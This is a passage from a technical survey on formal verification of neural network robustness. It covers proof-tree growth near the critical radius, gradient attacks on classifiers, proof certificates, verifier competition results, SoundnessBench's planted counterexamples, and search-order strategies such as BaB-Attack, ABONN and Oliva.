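where the gap is the one at the root, equal to ε. Going from radius 0.6 to 0.85 raises the number of leaves from 16 to 512. If the region stays at 0.6 and only the slack falls, from 0.4 to 0.15, the tree has 256 leaves. If the slack stays at 0.4 and only the region grows to 0.85, it has 64. Both changes lengthen the proof, but here the loss of slack does most of the work.

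In the formula, the tree's size depends only on the ratio between the slack and the gap, so halving both leaves it unchanged. Troxell and colleagues include a closely related ratio, estimated from samples and interval bounds, in their profile of what makes an instance difficult.

With more inputs, a verifier that can explore only a fixed number of leaves stops further below the critical radius. With 100 inputs the critical radius is still 1, but a proof at radius 0.6 needs 34 signs, or about 17 billion leaves. A verifier limited to a million leaves can prove the ten-input query at every radius below 1, but the hundred-input query only up to a radius of about 0.56. On the hundred-input query, an experiment with a time limit would show a short, steep rise in proof length, followed by timeouts over the remaining 44% of the way to ε*.

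A tighter relaxation removes this growth in proof length. With inputs between −ε and ε, the triangle relaxation bounds ReLU(x) above by (x + ε)/2 and ReLU(−x) above by (−x + ε)/2. The x cancels in the sum, so the relaxation bounds |x| by ε, its true maximum. The bound at the root is then 1 − ε, which is exactly the slack, so the verifier proves every radius below 1 without splitting. The peak disappears even though the instance and its critical radius are unchanged, so its width and height depend on both the instance and the solver.

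Real tools show the same dependence. *A Unified View* compares two verifiers that both split on ReLUs and use the triangle relaxation. Planet builds the relaxation once for the whole region, while the other verifier rebuilds it after every split, using the narrower ranges of the new case. Rebuilding took about 1.7 seconds per case, compared with 0.0015 seconds for Planet. The rebuilding verifier still did significantly better on the ACAS collision-avoidance networks because it needed far fewer cases.

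The ratio of slack to gap also explains how Soltanalian's networks can be hard despite their large slack. For a formula with m clauses, the safety threshold on the output is 19m/60. In the robust instances the true maximum is at most 18m/60, so the slack is at least m/60. But for any formula, setting every input to one half lets the triangle relaxation reach an output of 20m/60, so its bound on the slack is −m/60 before any noise is added. The slack grows with m, but the gap is always m/60 larger, so splitting has to make up a larger shortfall.

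### Splitting neurons and splitting inputs

Splitting on neurons limits the length of a proof. With U unstable neurons there are at most 2^U fully split cases, and a linear program finds the exact minimum in each, so the limit holds however small the positive slack is. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that if tighter bounds show ten more neurons to be stable, the worst-case number of cases falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

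Splitting the input box has no such ceiling if the bounds remain inexact on small boxes. Consider one input between −1 and 1 and the margin

s + ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) − 1.

Both neurons are always on, so the margin equals the slack s everywhere. But interval arithmetic treats the two neurons separately, and on a box of width w its lower bound on the margin is s − w, so it can't prove a box until the box is narrower than s. Repeated halving takes 32 boxes for a slack of 0.1, 256 for 0.01 and 2,048 for 0.001, and the number grows without limit as the slack goes to zero. A bound that keeps x as a symbol proves the query immediately, because x cancels.

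Researchers in global optimisation call this the cluster problem, because the boxes that are hard to eliminate gather around the point where the function is smallest. *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization* (Du and Kearfott, 1994) analyses it for functions of several variables. The severity of the problem depends on how quickly the relaxation gap shrinks as a box gets smaller. Suppose the gap on a box of width w is at most K × w^β, where β is the convergence order. In the worst case, the box around the minimiser closes only when K × w^β is less than the slack s, so its width must be below (s/K)^(1/β).

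The neighbouring boxes have to be nearly as small. If the function is smooth and curves upwards from its minimum, the margin stays below 2s out to a distance proportional to √s. Filling that neighbourhood in n dimensions takes a number of boxes proportional to

s^(n(1/2 − 1/β)).

With first-order bounds, such as plain interval arithmetic, β is 1 and the exponent is −n/2. For ten inputs, halving the slack multiplies the number of boxes by 32. With second-order bounds, the exponent is zero, so the number of boxes near the minimum doesn't depend on the slack.

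Du and Kearfott confirmed this difference on the function (x₁ + 1)² + (x₂ − 1)². They divided the search area until all remaining boxes had reached a chosen width, then halved that width and repeated the search. With first-order bounds, the five searches left 119, 236, 467, 927 and 1,057 boxes, roughly the expected doubling each time except the last. With second-order bounds, the count stayed between 11 and 14. They note that no cluster forms when the lower bound is exact.

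Second-order bounds can still require many boxes when the number of inputs, n, is large. *The cluster problem revisited* (Wechsung, Schaber and Barton, 2013) compares the constant K with λ, the smallest curvature of the function at its minimum. One box is enough if K is at most λ/8, and 1 + 2n boxes are enough if K is at most λ/4. Above 9λ/4, the paper's limit on the number of boxes grows exponentially with n. Two relaxations of the same order can therefore behave very differently, as the interval and triangle bounds did in the ten-input example.

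These formulas need care when applied to ReLU networks, because a ReLU margin consists of linear pieces and its minimum usually lies on a crease between pieces or on the boundary of the box. Kannan and Barton's *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization* extends the theory to problems with constraints, which is closer to this situation. If the margin rises linearly in every direction from the minimum, first-order bounds leave roughly the same number of boxes open at each scale, so the total grows only with the logarithm of 1/s. If the margin stays constant in some directions, as in the one-input example, the total grows as a power of 1/s.

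### Exceptions to steady growth

The containment argument requires a verifier to make the same splits at every radius and its bounds to respond predictably as the radius changes. Current verifiers often meet neither condition, so a query slightly closer to ε* can take slightly less computation.

Most branch-and-bound verifiers choose the next neuron to split from the bounds of the current case, as *Learning to Split* (2025) describes. A small change in radius can alter a choice near the root, and the two search trees then have nothing in common below that point. This can greatly affect the size of the tree. Le Bodic and Nemhauser compare a variable that improves the bound by 10 on each branch with one that improves it by 2 on one branch and 49 on the other. The standard scoring rule in integer programming multiplies the two gains, so it ranks the first variable higher, by 100 to 98. The first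 variable is the better choice when the bound must improve by up to 40 in total, but when it must improve by 1,000, choosing that variable leads to a tree 323 million times larger than choosing the second. A harder query may happen to lead the solver to a better order of splits.

Optimised bounds also cause irregularity. The gradient ascent in α,β-CROWN adjusts the slope of the line that bounds each unstable neuron's output from below. After a split, the adjusted relaxation may allow behaviours that the parent's relaxation excluded, so the bound can get worse. The triangle relaxation avoids this problem because each split can only shrink the set of behaviours it allows.

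In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the trees that α,β-CROWN built on 500 problems from five image networks and checked whether the bound ever fell between a case and the case below it. On four of the networks, the bound never fell along 97% to 99% of the paths from the root. On the fifth, an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, the figure was 72%, even though 96.6% of the individual splits did not lower the bound. The figure by path is lower because a single split that lowers the bound near the root counts against every path beneath it.

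Their new verifier uses this regularity. It measures how much the bound has risen over the splits made so far, extrapolates linearly to the depth at which the bound should reach zero, and jumps there, skipping the cases in between. This is the same calculation as dividing the shortfall by the gain per split. The verifier's average running time was 17% to 29% lower than that of α,β-CROWN, although on some problems the extrapolation overshot and the run took up to 17% longer. The time saved on real networks is some evidence that treating the gain as constant is a workable approximation.

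Some verifiers also derive rules from the cases they close. In the four-neuron proof by Duong and colleagues, closing the case where the neuron was off produced the rule that it must be on. On larger problems, such a rule may involve several neurons and exclude combinations elsewhere in the tree without further bounding. Their verifier also restarts the search occasionally, keeping the rules but changing the order of the splits. The rules it derives, and how early it derives them, depend on the path the search takes.

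All of these mechanisms make the curve of tree size against radius uneven, but trees still tend to grow near the critical radius because the branch with the worst input has to close on whatever slack is left. How uneven the curve is in practice remains unclear, because measurements of tree size against slack are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Ren and colleagues come close to providing them, since their trees include the bound at every node, but they report tree sizes by network: 163 for an MNIST network with 512 ReLUs and 2,535 for one with 1,024. Without the slack of each problem, we cannot tell how much of this difference comes from network size and how much from closeness to the critical radius.

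## Why counterexamples far beyond the critical radius are found quickly

Just below the critical radius, a verifier must prove every branch safe with very little margin. Once the radius exceeds the critical value, it only needs to find one misclassified input. Such inputs are rare at first but become easier to find as the radius grows.

### How the violating set grows

At ε* the slack is zero, so two classes tie at the worst inputs in the box. Often there is only one such input. If the margin is linear over the box, it is lowest at a corner, or along a whole face if some input coordinates don't affect it. In the two-neuron example, the only tie is at x = 3. The symmetric ten-input example is unusual because all 1,024 corners tie. As ε grows beyond ε*, the violating set never shrinks.

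For a linear margin, we can calculate how fast the set of counterexamples grows with the radius. Our example has ten inputs, a reference input of zero, and the margin 1 − (x₁ + … + x₁₀)/10. The critical radius is 1, where the margin reaches zero only at the corner with every input equal to 1. The last column of the table assumes that an attack pushes each input to one end of its range, and shows how many inputs can go to the wrong end while the result is still a counterexample.

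| Radius | Share of the box misclassified | Inputs that can go the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 in 9.6 billion | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 405 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 in 12 | 3 |

With 784 inputs and the same kind of margin, random sampling will almost certainly fail even at twice the critical radius, because a misclassified point lies at least 24 standard deviations from the average. But an attack that pushes every pixel to one end of its range still succeeds at that radius if almost a quarter of the pixels are pushed the wrong way. At 1.1 times the critical radius, it succeeds only if fewer than 5% are. An attack therefore needs only a rough estimate of the right direction when the radius is far beyond ε*.

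### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The gradient supplies that direction. For a box-shaped region, projected gradient descent usually works as follows:

1. Start at the reference input or at a random point in the box.
2. Compute the margin. If it is negative, stop and return the input as a counterexample.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the margin changes with each input. One backward pass through the network yields all the rates together.
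4. Move each input by a fixed step in whichever direction lowers the margin.
5. Reset any input that has left its allowed range to the nearest end of that range, and go back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the attack restarts from another point or stops. A box limits each input separately, so moving one input less would not let another move further. Every input therefore moves by the same amount, however sensitive the margin is to it.

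Take a network with two inputs, a reference input of (0, 0) and the margin

1.2 − 2x₁ + x₂ + 3 × ReLU(x₁ − 0.3).

Its critical radius is 0.6. At radius 0.8, with steps of 0.2, the attack succeeds on its fourth step:

| Step | Input | Margin | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0, 0) | 1.2 | (−2, 1) |
| 1 | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.6 | (−2, 1) |
| 2 | (0.4, −0.4) | 0.3 | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (0.2, −0.6) | 0.2 | (−2, 1) |
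| 4 | (0.4, −0.8) | −0.1 | |

A single step of 0.8 would have overshot the bend at x₁ = 0.3 and ended at (0.8, −0.8), where the margin is 0.3. At radius 0.65, closer to ε*, even the short steps jump back and forth across the bend and miss the counterexample.

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) recount that Goodfellow and colleagues found adversarial examples in 2015 by taking a single full-length step, and that training on such examples made networks somewhat resistant to them. Madry and colleagues then showed that attacks with several steps still broke these networks.

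### A first-order estimate of the radius

The gradient also gives a quick estimate of how far an attack has to go. Let m be the margin at x0 and g₁, …, g_d the entries of its gradient there. For a small change δ, the margin is approximately

m + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d.

Inside a box of radius ε, each term is lowest when δᵢ is ε in size and opposite in sign to gᵢ, and it then contributes −ε|gᵢ|. The margin reaches zero when ε times the sum of the |gᵢ| equals m, so the estimated radius is

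m / (|g₁| + … + |g_d|).

In the two-input example, this gives 1.2/(2 + 1) = 0.4, while the true critical radius is 0.6. The estimate is too low because the margin stops falling with x₁ at 0.3. If the margin fell faster further out, the estimate would be too high. The estimate alone therefore can't prove that a radius is safe or unsafe, but dividing m by an upper bound on the sum that holds throughout the box gives a radius that is certainly safe. With more than two classes, the calculation must be done separately for each rival class, because the runner-up at x0 is not always the first to overtake the predicted class.

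For images, the sum of the gradient entries' absolute values has hundreds of terms. Suppose the margin is 4 and the 784 entries have an average absolute value of 0.1. The sum is then 78.4, so the estimated radius is 4/78.4, or about 0.05, even though changing one pixel from black to white changes the margin by only about 0.1.

The effect of a small change to the input therefore depends heavily on how evenly the gradient is spread across its entries. Troxell and colleagues measure this spread with an effective dimension, the square of the sum of the absolute entries divided by the sum of their squares. It is close to 1 if a single input dominates and close to r if r inputs matter equally. For a gradient of a given Euclidean length, a change of radius ε has about 32 times as much effect when the effective dimension is 1,000 as when one input dominates. Seven of the image queries in their comparison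 had effective dimensions above 1,000. These queries were also hard to prove robust, and at most two of the five verifiers certified each one.

### Random networks are almost linear

The estimate is reliable only if the gradient stays nearly constant on the way to the decision boundary, which it provably does in networks with random weights. The theorems concern a single output whose sign gives the class, and they use Euclidean distance. An input with d coordinates of size about 1 has length about √d. With the usual scaling of the weights, the size of the output and the length of its gradient are both about 1. If the network is nearly linear, a step of length about 1 is therefore enough to change the sign. For d = 784, that is about 1/28 of the input's length.

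Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a result of this kind for networks of fixed depth in which each layer's width is a vanishing fraction of the previous layer's. They used gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. A short move turns off only a few of the neurons that were clearly on. The neurons that stay on keep the gradient from shrinking towards zero, so the output keeps falling until its sign changes. The distance moved is the input's length divided by √d, up to logarithmic factors.

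Bubeck and colleagues showed that a single gradient step is enough to find a counterexample in two-layer networks, without the earlier requirement that the hidden layer be narrow. For ReLU networks, their theorem covers widths from somewhat more than the number of inputs to almost exponential in a small power of that number. In these networks, they could also replace the gradient with a single fixed direction that works for most inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to a broader class of neurons.

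In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved that one step also works at any fixed depth, as long as no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. They also showed that some limit on depth is necessary, because if the depth grows as a suitable power of the number of inputs, a random network computes an almost constant function, which has no nearby sign change.

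The corresponding first-order radius for a box is the size of the output divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. When a gradient points in a random direction in d dimensions, that sum is about 0.8√d times the gradient's length. If the output and the gradient's length are both about 1, the radius is roughly 1.25/√d, or 0.045 for 784 inputs of size about 1.

The theorems assume that the input is independent of the weights, but training fits the weights to the data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) raises this objection and proves that, in some settings, training also leads two-layer ReLU networks to solutions with small adversarial perturbations, even though robust solutions exist.

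One possible reason is that training leaves some of the initial randomness in place. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies data confined to a low-dimensional subspace. Gradient training changes the weights only along that subspace, so the network stays randomly sensitive in all other directions. Smaller initial weights reduce this sensitivity, as does penalising large weights during training. If the initial weights have variance 1/d² instead of the standard 1/d, the gradient in those directions shrinks to order 1/√d, and the corresponding perturbation is about as long as the input.

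Trained networks provide some direct evidence too. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits, after scaling every image to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 test images, gradient descent found a counterexample within a few units. The hidden layers all had 100 neurons, so the experiment also covers networks outside their theorem, which requires shrinking layers. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks remain nearly linear in general.

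### Checking a counterexample and checking a proof

Checking a counterexample requires confirming that it lies in the box and running the network on it once, whereas a proof of robustness has to account for every input in the box.

Whether a box contains a counterexample is a question in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. Robustness is the opposite question, so it is in coNP, where the "no" answers have such certificates. For ReLU networks, finding out whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so deciding robustness is coNP-complete. Unless NP and coNP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt, no proof format that a computer can check quickly has short proofs for all robust queries.

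This asymmetry makes counterexamples easier to check than proofs of robustness, but it does not make them easy to find. A complete verifier that decides whether a counterexample exists also decides whether the network is robust, so its worst-case time is the same for both questions. However, a search can stop early if it happens to guess a counterexample, because checking that one input is enough to show that the network is not robust.

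In the hundred-input version of the earlier example, a proof at radius 0.999 based on interval arithmetic and sign splits has 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, while the certificate at radius 1.001 is a list of 100 numbers. A better proof system can reduce this difference. Here, the triangle relaxation proves the query without a split.

Some verifiers now record their robustness proofs. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), such a proof is a copy of the search tree with a list of multipliers at each leaf. A checker multiplies the leaf's linear inequalities by these multipliers and adds the results, which should produce an obvious contradiction.

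The earlier one-split proof for the two-neuron example at radius 2 takes only a few lines in this form. Suppose that a counterexample exists, so the margin is at most zero:

- If x ≥ 0, then 1.5 − x/2 ≤ 0 and x − 2 ≤ 0. Adding half of the second inequality to the first gives 0.5 ≤ 0.
- If x ≤ 0, the margin is 0.5 + y, where y is the output of the other neuron. Adding −y ≤ 0 to 0.5 + y ≤ 0 again gives 0.5 ≤ 0.

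On larger networks, the size of the tree is the problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the proofs of Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex, grow with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Storing a proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network.

Users then no longer have to trust the verifier, a large program optimised for speed. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that verifying the much simpler proof checker is enough, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first checker with its own formal proof of correctness. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) combined Marabou with a logic solver to produce proofs in a standard format that an independent program can check, and obtained valid proofs in the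 vast majority of their test cases. The annual competition does not yet require such proofs, though Ladner and colleagues describe proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal.

### Stopping at the first success

The full search tree keeps growing as the radius increases past ε*, but an attack doesn't need to explore it. Each round of the attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, regardless of the radius or the number of unstable neurons. If the attack finds a counterexample, the verifier doesn't need to bound any cases.

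When the attack fails, branch and bound can also find a counterexample sooner at a larger radius, even if the tree grows. Suppose a tree has N leaves that take equal time to check, V of them contain counterexamples, and the verifier visits the leaves in random order and recognises a counterexample whenever it reaches one. On average it then visits (N + 1)/(V + 1) leaves. With 1,024 leaves, one of which contains a counterexample, that is about 512, only half of what a full proof requires. If a larger radius quadruples the tree to 4,096 leaves but raises the number containing counterexamples to 100, the average falls to about 41.

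A verifier can find counterexamples sooner by choosing a good search order than by relying on chance. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* introduces a verifier, Oliva, that prioritises cases with very negative bounds and many splits behind them. In a small example, Oliva expands a case with a bound of −2 before its sibling at −1.8 and finds a counterexample two visits sooner than a first-come, first-served search. Across 690 problems, its largest speed-ups were 25-fold on MNIST and 80-fold on CIFAR-10, and it helped most on problems that had a counterexample.

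### Solving times in 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements mostly show that verifiers settle violated queries faster than they prove safe ones, provided that the attack works. The 2026 competition included 186 safety queries on ACAS Xu networks, 47 of them violated. In the running times that Ladner and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN took between 0.27 and 0.51 seconds on every violated query. Its proof times varied much more. Some proofs took 0.26 seconds, many took between one and three, and one took 12.9.

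Much of the speed comes from the attack. SuperSimple, the baseline tool that never splits, found all 662 known counterexamples for a set of sentence classifiers but proved only 161 of the 418 robust queries. On another set, with artificially destabilised neurons, it found all 24 counterexamples and proved 28 of 96 robust queries.

The gap is wider on harder image networks. In one batch of ten queries on networks trained for robustness, α,β-CROWN found the only known counterexample in 20 seconds. It proved six other queries, taking 7 to 481 seconds each, and left three unresolved. The organisers had chosen these queries to cover a range of running times in an earlier test, so the spread partly reflects that selection.

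These results compare violated queries with robust ones but don't record how far each query was from its critical radius. They therefore can't show directly that the time to find a counterexample falls as ε moves further past ε*.

Violated queries can also be slow for current tools. Bright, a branch-and-bound verifier in the same competition, answered most of the violated ACAS Xu queries in about 0.35 seconds but needed 48.9 seconds for one. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that a plain branch-and-bound search ran for its full 1,000-second limit on many violated queries for a CIFAR-10 network, while a search that prioritized promising cases solved them much faster.

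## Counterexamples just beyond the critical radius that attacks miss

With a linear margin, the first counterexample above ε* is usually a single corner of the box. A gradient attack goes straight to it because the gradient is the same everywhere. If the gradient varies across the box, an attack can start in the wrong direction and never reach the counterexample. The verifier can then take about as long on a violated query as on a proof.

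### Tilting the ten-input example

In the earlier ten-input network, all 1,024 corners of the box became counterexamples at the same radius. Weighting each ReLU(xᵢ) by 1.1 breaks that tie. The margin is now 1 minus one tenth of the sum, over all ten inputs, of

1.1 × ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

Each input lowers the margin slightly more at +ε than at −ε. At a corner with k positive inputs, the margin is 1 − ε(1 + k/100). It is lowest where all ten inputs are positive, so the slack is 1 − 1.1ε and the critical radius is 1/1.1, or about 0.909.

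A gradient attack pushes every input away from zero, whichever side it starts on. If x₃ starts at −0.01, the attack moves it to −ε, although +ε would lower the margin further. From a random starting point, the attack therefore ends at the corner with the same signs as that point, and it succeeds only if that corner is a counterexample.

| Radius | ε/ε* | Positive inputs needed | Misclassified corners | Chance of success per start |
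|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.915 | 1.007 | 10 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.93 | 1.023 | 8 or more | 56 | 5.5% |
| 0.955 | 1.051 | 5 or more | 638 | 62% |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | any number | 1,024 | 100% |

(At radius 1.0 the all-negative corner is an exact tie, which counts as a failure of robustness.)

Restarting the attack helps more at larger radii. A hundred random starts all fail about 91% of the time at radius 0.915, but only about 0.4% of the time at 0.93. So with ten inputs, the difficult range above ε* is narrow.

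Adding inputs widens the range of radii where counterexamples exist but attacks miss them. With 100 inputs and the same weights, the critical radius is still 0.909, but an attack at radius 0.93 succeeds only if at least 76 inputs start out positive, which has a chance of about 1 in 11 million. At 0.955, only 48 inputs have to start out positive, and the chance of success rises to 69%.

Other searches that use little compute succeed on this network. Flipping any input from −ε to +ε lowers the margin, so a search that tries one flip at a time reaches the all-positive corner in at most ten flips.

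### Ten splits or a thousand

Branch and bound will eventually find the corner, but the time it takes depends on the order in which it visits the cases. Suppose the verifier uses interval arithmetic, splits on the sign of one input at a time, and tests a corner once it has fixed all ten signs. At radius 0.915, the verifier cannot close any case until all ten signs are fixed, so the full tree has 1,023 splits and 1,024 leaves, only one of which contains a counterexample.

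Fixing a sign as positive raises the lower bound by 0.0915, and fixing it as negative raises it by about 0.1007. The positive half of every split therefore has the lower bound. Three search orders give very different results:

- A depth-first search that always enters the negative half first needs all 1,023 splits.
- A depth-first search that always enters the half with the lower bound needs ten.
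- A search that keeps all open cases in one queue and always splits the one with the lowest bound needs 512.

The third result occurs because every split raises the bound, so deep cases seem less likely than shallow ones to contain a counterexample. Although the bounds favour the correct half at every split, the search keeps returning to the shallow cases. It splits all 511 cases with eight or fewer fixed signs before it makes the last split on the path to the counterexample.

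The same thing happens on real networks. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) observe that verifiers typically split the case with the worst bound first. This generally produces a wide, shallow tree, which is poorly suited to finding counterexamples.

The tighter triangle relaxation makes the search unnecessary. It bounds each input's contribution by 1.05ε + 0.05xᵢ, which is largest at xᵢ = ε. The relaxation therefore has its minimum at the all-positive corner, and running the network on that input reveals the counterexample.

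### Counterexamples planted during training

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to have counterexamples that attacks miss. They wanted to catch verifiers that wrongly report robustness, which is difficult when no other tool can find a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, for example, the verifier Marabou reported robustness for every query in a set for vision transformers, a type of image network. No tool found a counterexample, but Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound.

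The benchmark has 26 small networks, each with two classes and 10 to 75 inputs. Each network has ten queries with a planted counterexample and ten regular queries without one. The reference inputs and their classes are random, and the radius is 0.2 or 0.5. To plant a counterexample, Zhou and colleagues chose a random point near a corner of the box, with every coordinate at least 98% of the radius away from the reference input.

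Training had two conflicting goals. One part of the training objective raised the wrong class's score above the correct class's at the planted point, but stopped once the lead reached 0.01, because a larger lead tended to make the point easier for attacks to find. The other part trained the network to correctly classify the inputs produced by gradient attacks on all the queries. Training on new attack inputs often undid what the network had learned from earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues trained on the inputs from the latest 300 rounds together.

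Removing either technique left few or no counterexamples hidden. In four settings of a small convolutional network, an average of 5.8 to 10 of the 10 planted counterexamples stayed hidden when the objective capped the lead, compared with 0 to 1.2 when it did not. None stayed hidden when training used only the latest attack inputs.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked the finished networks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 gradient steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In two networks they examined more closely, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 away from a correctly classified input in a box of radius 0.5, and 0.00073 away in a box of radius 0.2.

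Four verifiers had 100 seconds for each query. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each ran once with neuron splitting and once with input splitting, and the other two were PyRAT and Marabou, which was tested in two versions. The verifiers found few of the hidden counterexamples, and PyRAT found none. The highest figure, 65% for α,β-CROWN on networks with sigmoid activations, is an average over two networks. α,β-CROWN found the only hidden counterexample in one network and three of the ten in the other, or four of eleven in total.

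Some verifiers wrongly reported robustness:

| Verifier | Hidden counterexamples in queries reported robust | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou 2023 | 29 | tanh and vision transformer |
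| Marabou 2024 | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a library that both use to compute bounds. The library treated every pooling window as moving by its own width, a bug its developers have since fixed. This bug is unrelated to the rounding problems that can produce wrong verdicts very close to ε*. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to the Gurobi solver. On ReLU networks with only convolutional and fully connected layers, no verifier wrongly reported robustness, and nearly all the planted queries stayed unresolved.

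Training can hide a counterexample from attacks even when the query's radius is well above the critical radius ε*. The distance from the reference input to the nearest counterexample determines ε*, but whether an attack finds that counterexample depends on the size of the misclassified pocket and the gradients around it. If the nearest pocket is tiny and lies halfway to the edge of the box, the query's radius is about twice ε*, yet the pocket could be just as hard to find as one near the edge. Enlarging the box would not enlarge the pocket, so the query could stay hard well beyond ε*.

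The queries in SoundnessBench may still be close to ε*, because the planted counterexamples are at the edge of the box. If a box contains no other counterexamples, its radius is at most about 2% above ε*. But undiscovered counterexamples could be closer to the reference input, so the true critical radii are unknown.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of SoundnessBench in which every query has a counterexample, so any UNSAT answer probably indicates a bug. Later tools may find counterexamples that earlier ones missed. In the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues, tools found counterexamples for many SoundnessBench queries, often within 30 seconds.

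### Searching over on-off patterns

Gradient attacks search over inputs, whereas BaB-Attack, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, searches over the on-off patterns of the neurons, as a verifier does.

BaB-Attack runs two searches in parallel. One works down from the top of the tree, splitting several neurons at once, bounding all the resulting cases on a graphics processor, and keeping a random selection that favours the lowest bounds. This search gets deep into the tree quickly, but it does not return to the cases it drops, so failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. An exact solver then looks for counterexamples in the most promising cases.

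The other search starts from near misses, which are inputs from earlier attacks whose margins are small but still positive. It takes one near miss and fixes most of the network's neurons in the on or off state they have for that input. It frees only the neurons whose states differ among the collected near misses, and an exact solver looks for the best combination of states for those neurons.

Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on 3,200 images across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The images had survived AutoAttack and two gradient attacks with 500 restarts each, but α,β-CROWN could not prove them robust. BaB-Attack found counterexamples for 88 of them, while Gurobi, working on the whole problem with the same one-hour limit, found 56. On the three most difficult networks, BaB-Attack's successful runs averaged 66 to 167 seconds, compared with 938 to 2,210 for Gurobi.

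They also tried six other attacks that search over inputs. The best of these found seven counterexamples by changing random square patches of the image, without using gradients.

Most of BaB-Attack's success came from its near-miss search. On an MNIST network with 616 unresolved images, a search down the tree found 4 counterexamples when it chose cases at random and 6 when it used the bounds to choose them. Adding the near-miss search brought the total to 31. Zhang says in the slides *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* that BaB-Attack has become part of α,β-CROWN.

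### Changing the order of exploration

A complete verifier can search for counterexamples more aggressively and still prove robustness if it eventually visits every case. Two verifiers from 2025 do this. Fukuda and colleagues describe ABONN in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* presents Oliva.

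Both give each open case the same score. By default, the score is the average of a depth term (the number of splits behind the case divided by the number of neurons) and a bound term (the case's bound divided by the lowest bound). In the tilted example, the bound term is higher for the positive half of each split. The bound rises with depth, so a search that always chooses the lowest bound returns to shallow cases. The depth term offsets this rise. With enough weight on depth, always choosing the highest score takes ten splits instead of 512.

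The score can still mislead the search, so ABONN adds a bonus for branches it has rarely visited, a technique from Monte Carlo tree search. Oliva has a greedy version that always follows the score and a randomised version that explores less promising branches early on, then gradually stops. On some difficult violated queries where ABONN failed, repeated runs of the randomised version found a counterexample.

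ABONN's benefits vary widely between networks. On the smallest of three CIFAR-10 networks, it settled 106 of 115 queries within 1,000 seconds, while a breadth-first search settled 27. But on two MNIST networks it settled slightly fewer than the breadth-first search, 92 against 95 and 57 against 59. The paper's abstract gives a maximum speed-up of 24.7 times on CIFAR-10, although the results section gives speed-ups of 20 to 80 times.

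Oliva's 80-fold speed-up on CIFAR-10 was exceptional. The median speed-up over a breadth-first search was about 2.2. On the MNIST networks the median was between 1.04 and 1.17, and the slowest case took about 50 times as long as the breadth-first search.

The gains are mainly on violated queries. Oliva took about as long as the breadth-first search on robust ones. ABONN showed the same pattern on the smaller MNIST network, but on the deepest CIFAR-10 network it was also faster on robust queries. Fukuda and colleagues suspect this is because the new order led the splitting rule to choose better neurons.

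These comparisons probably overstate how much the order matters for a verifier with a good attack. The published algorithms for ABONN, Oliva and the breadth-first baseline do not start with a gradient attack, and running one first might have settled some violated queries immediately. The experiments also ran on an eight-core processor, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it is designed for graphics processors.

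In the 2026 competition, ACT, an entrant that draws on both search methods, found 14 counterexamples in a set of queries for CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. SuperSimple, which never splits, found 33, so a simple attack was enough for those queries. The two entrants differ in too many ways for this to be a fair test of exploration order.

### What a timeout means

When a verifier times out in the unresolved interval, the query could be either robust or violated. In the tilted example, interval arithmetic proves robustness at every radius below 0.476, and a gradient attack is certain to succeed at radii of 1.0 and above. Suppose branch and bound times out at radii of 0.88 and 0.93. The first query is robust and the second is violated, but the verifier reports a timeout for both.

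About five-sixths of the range from 0.476 to 1.0 is robust, but that proportion depends on the tools. A looser relaxation extends the range down to include more robust radii, and a weaker attack extends it up to include more violated radii. Estimating the probability that a timed-out query is robust therefore requires knowing how often the tools fail on each kind of query.

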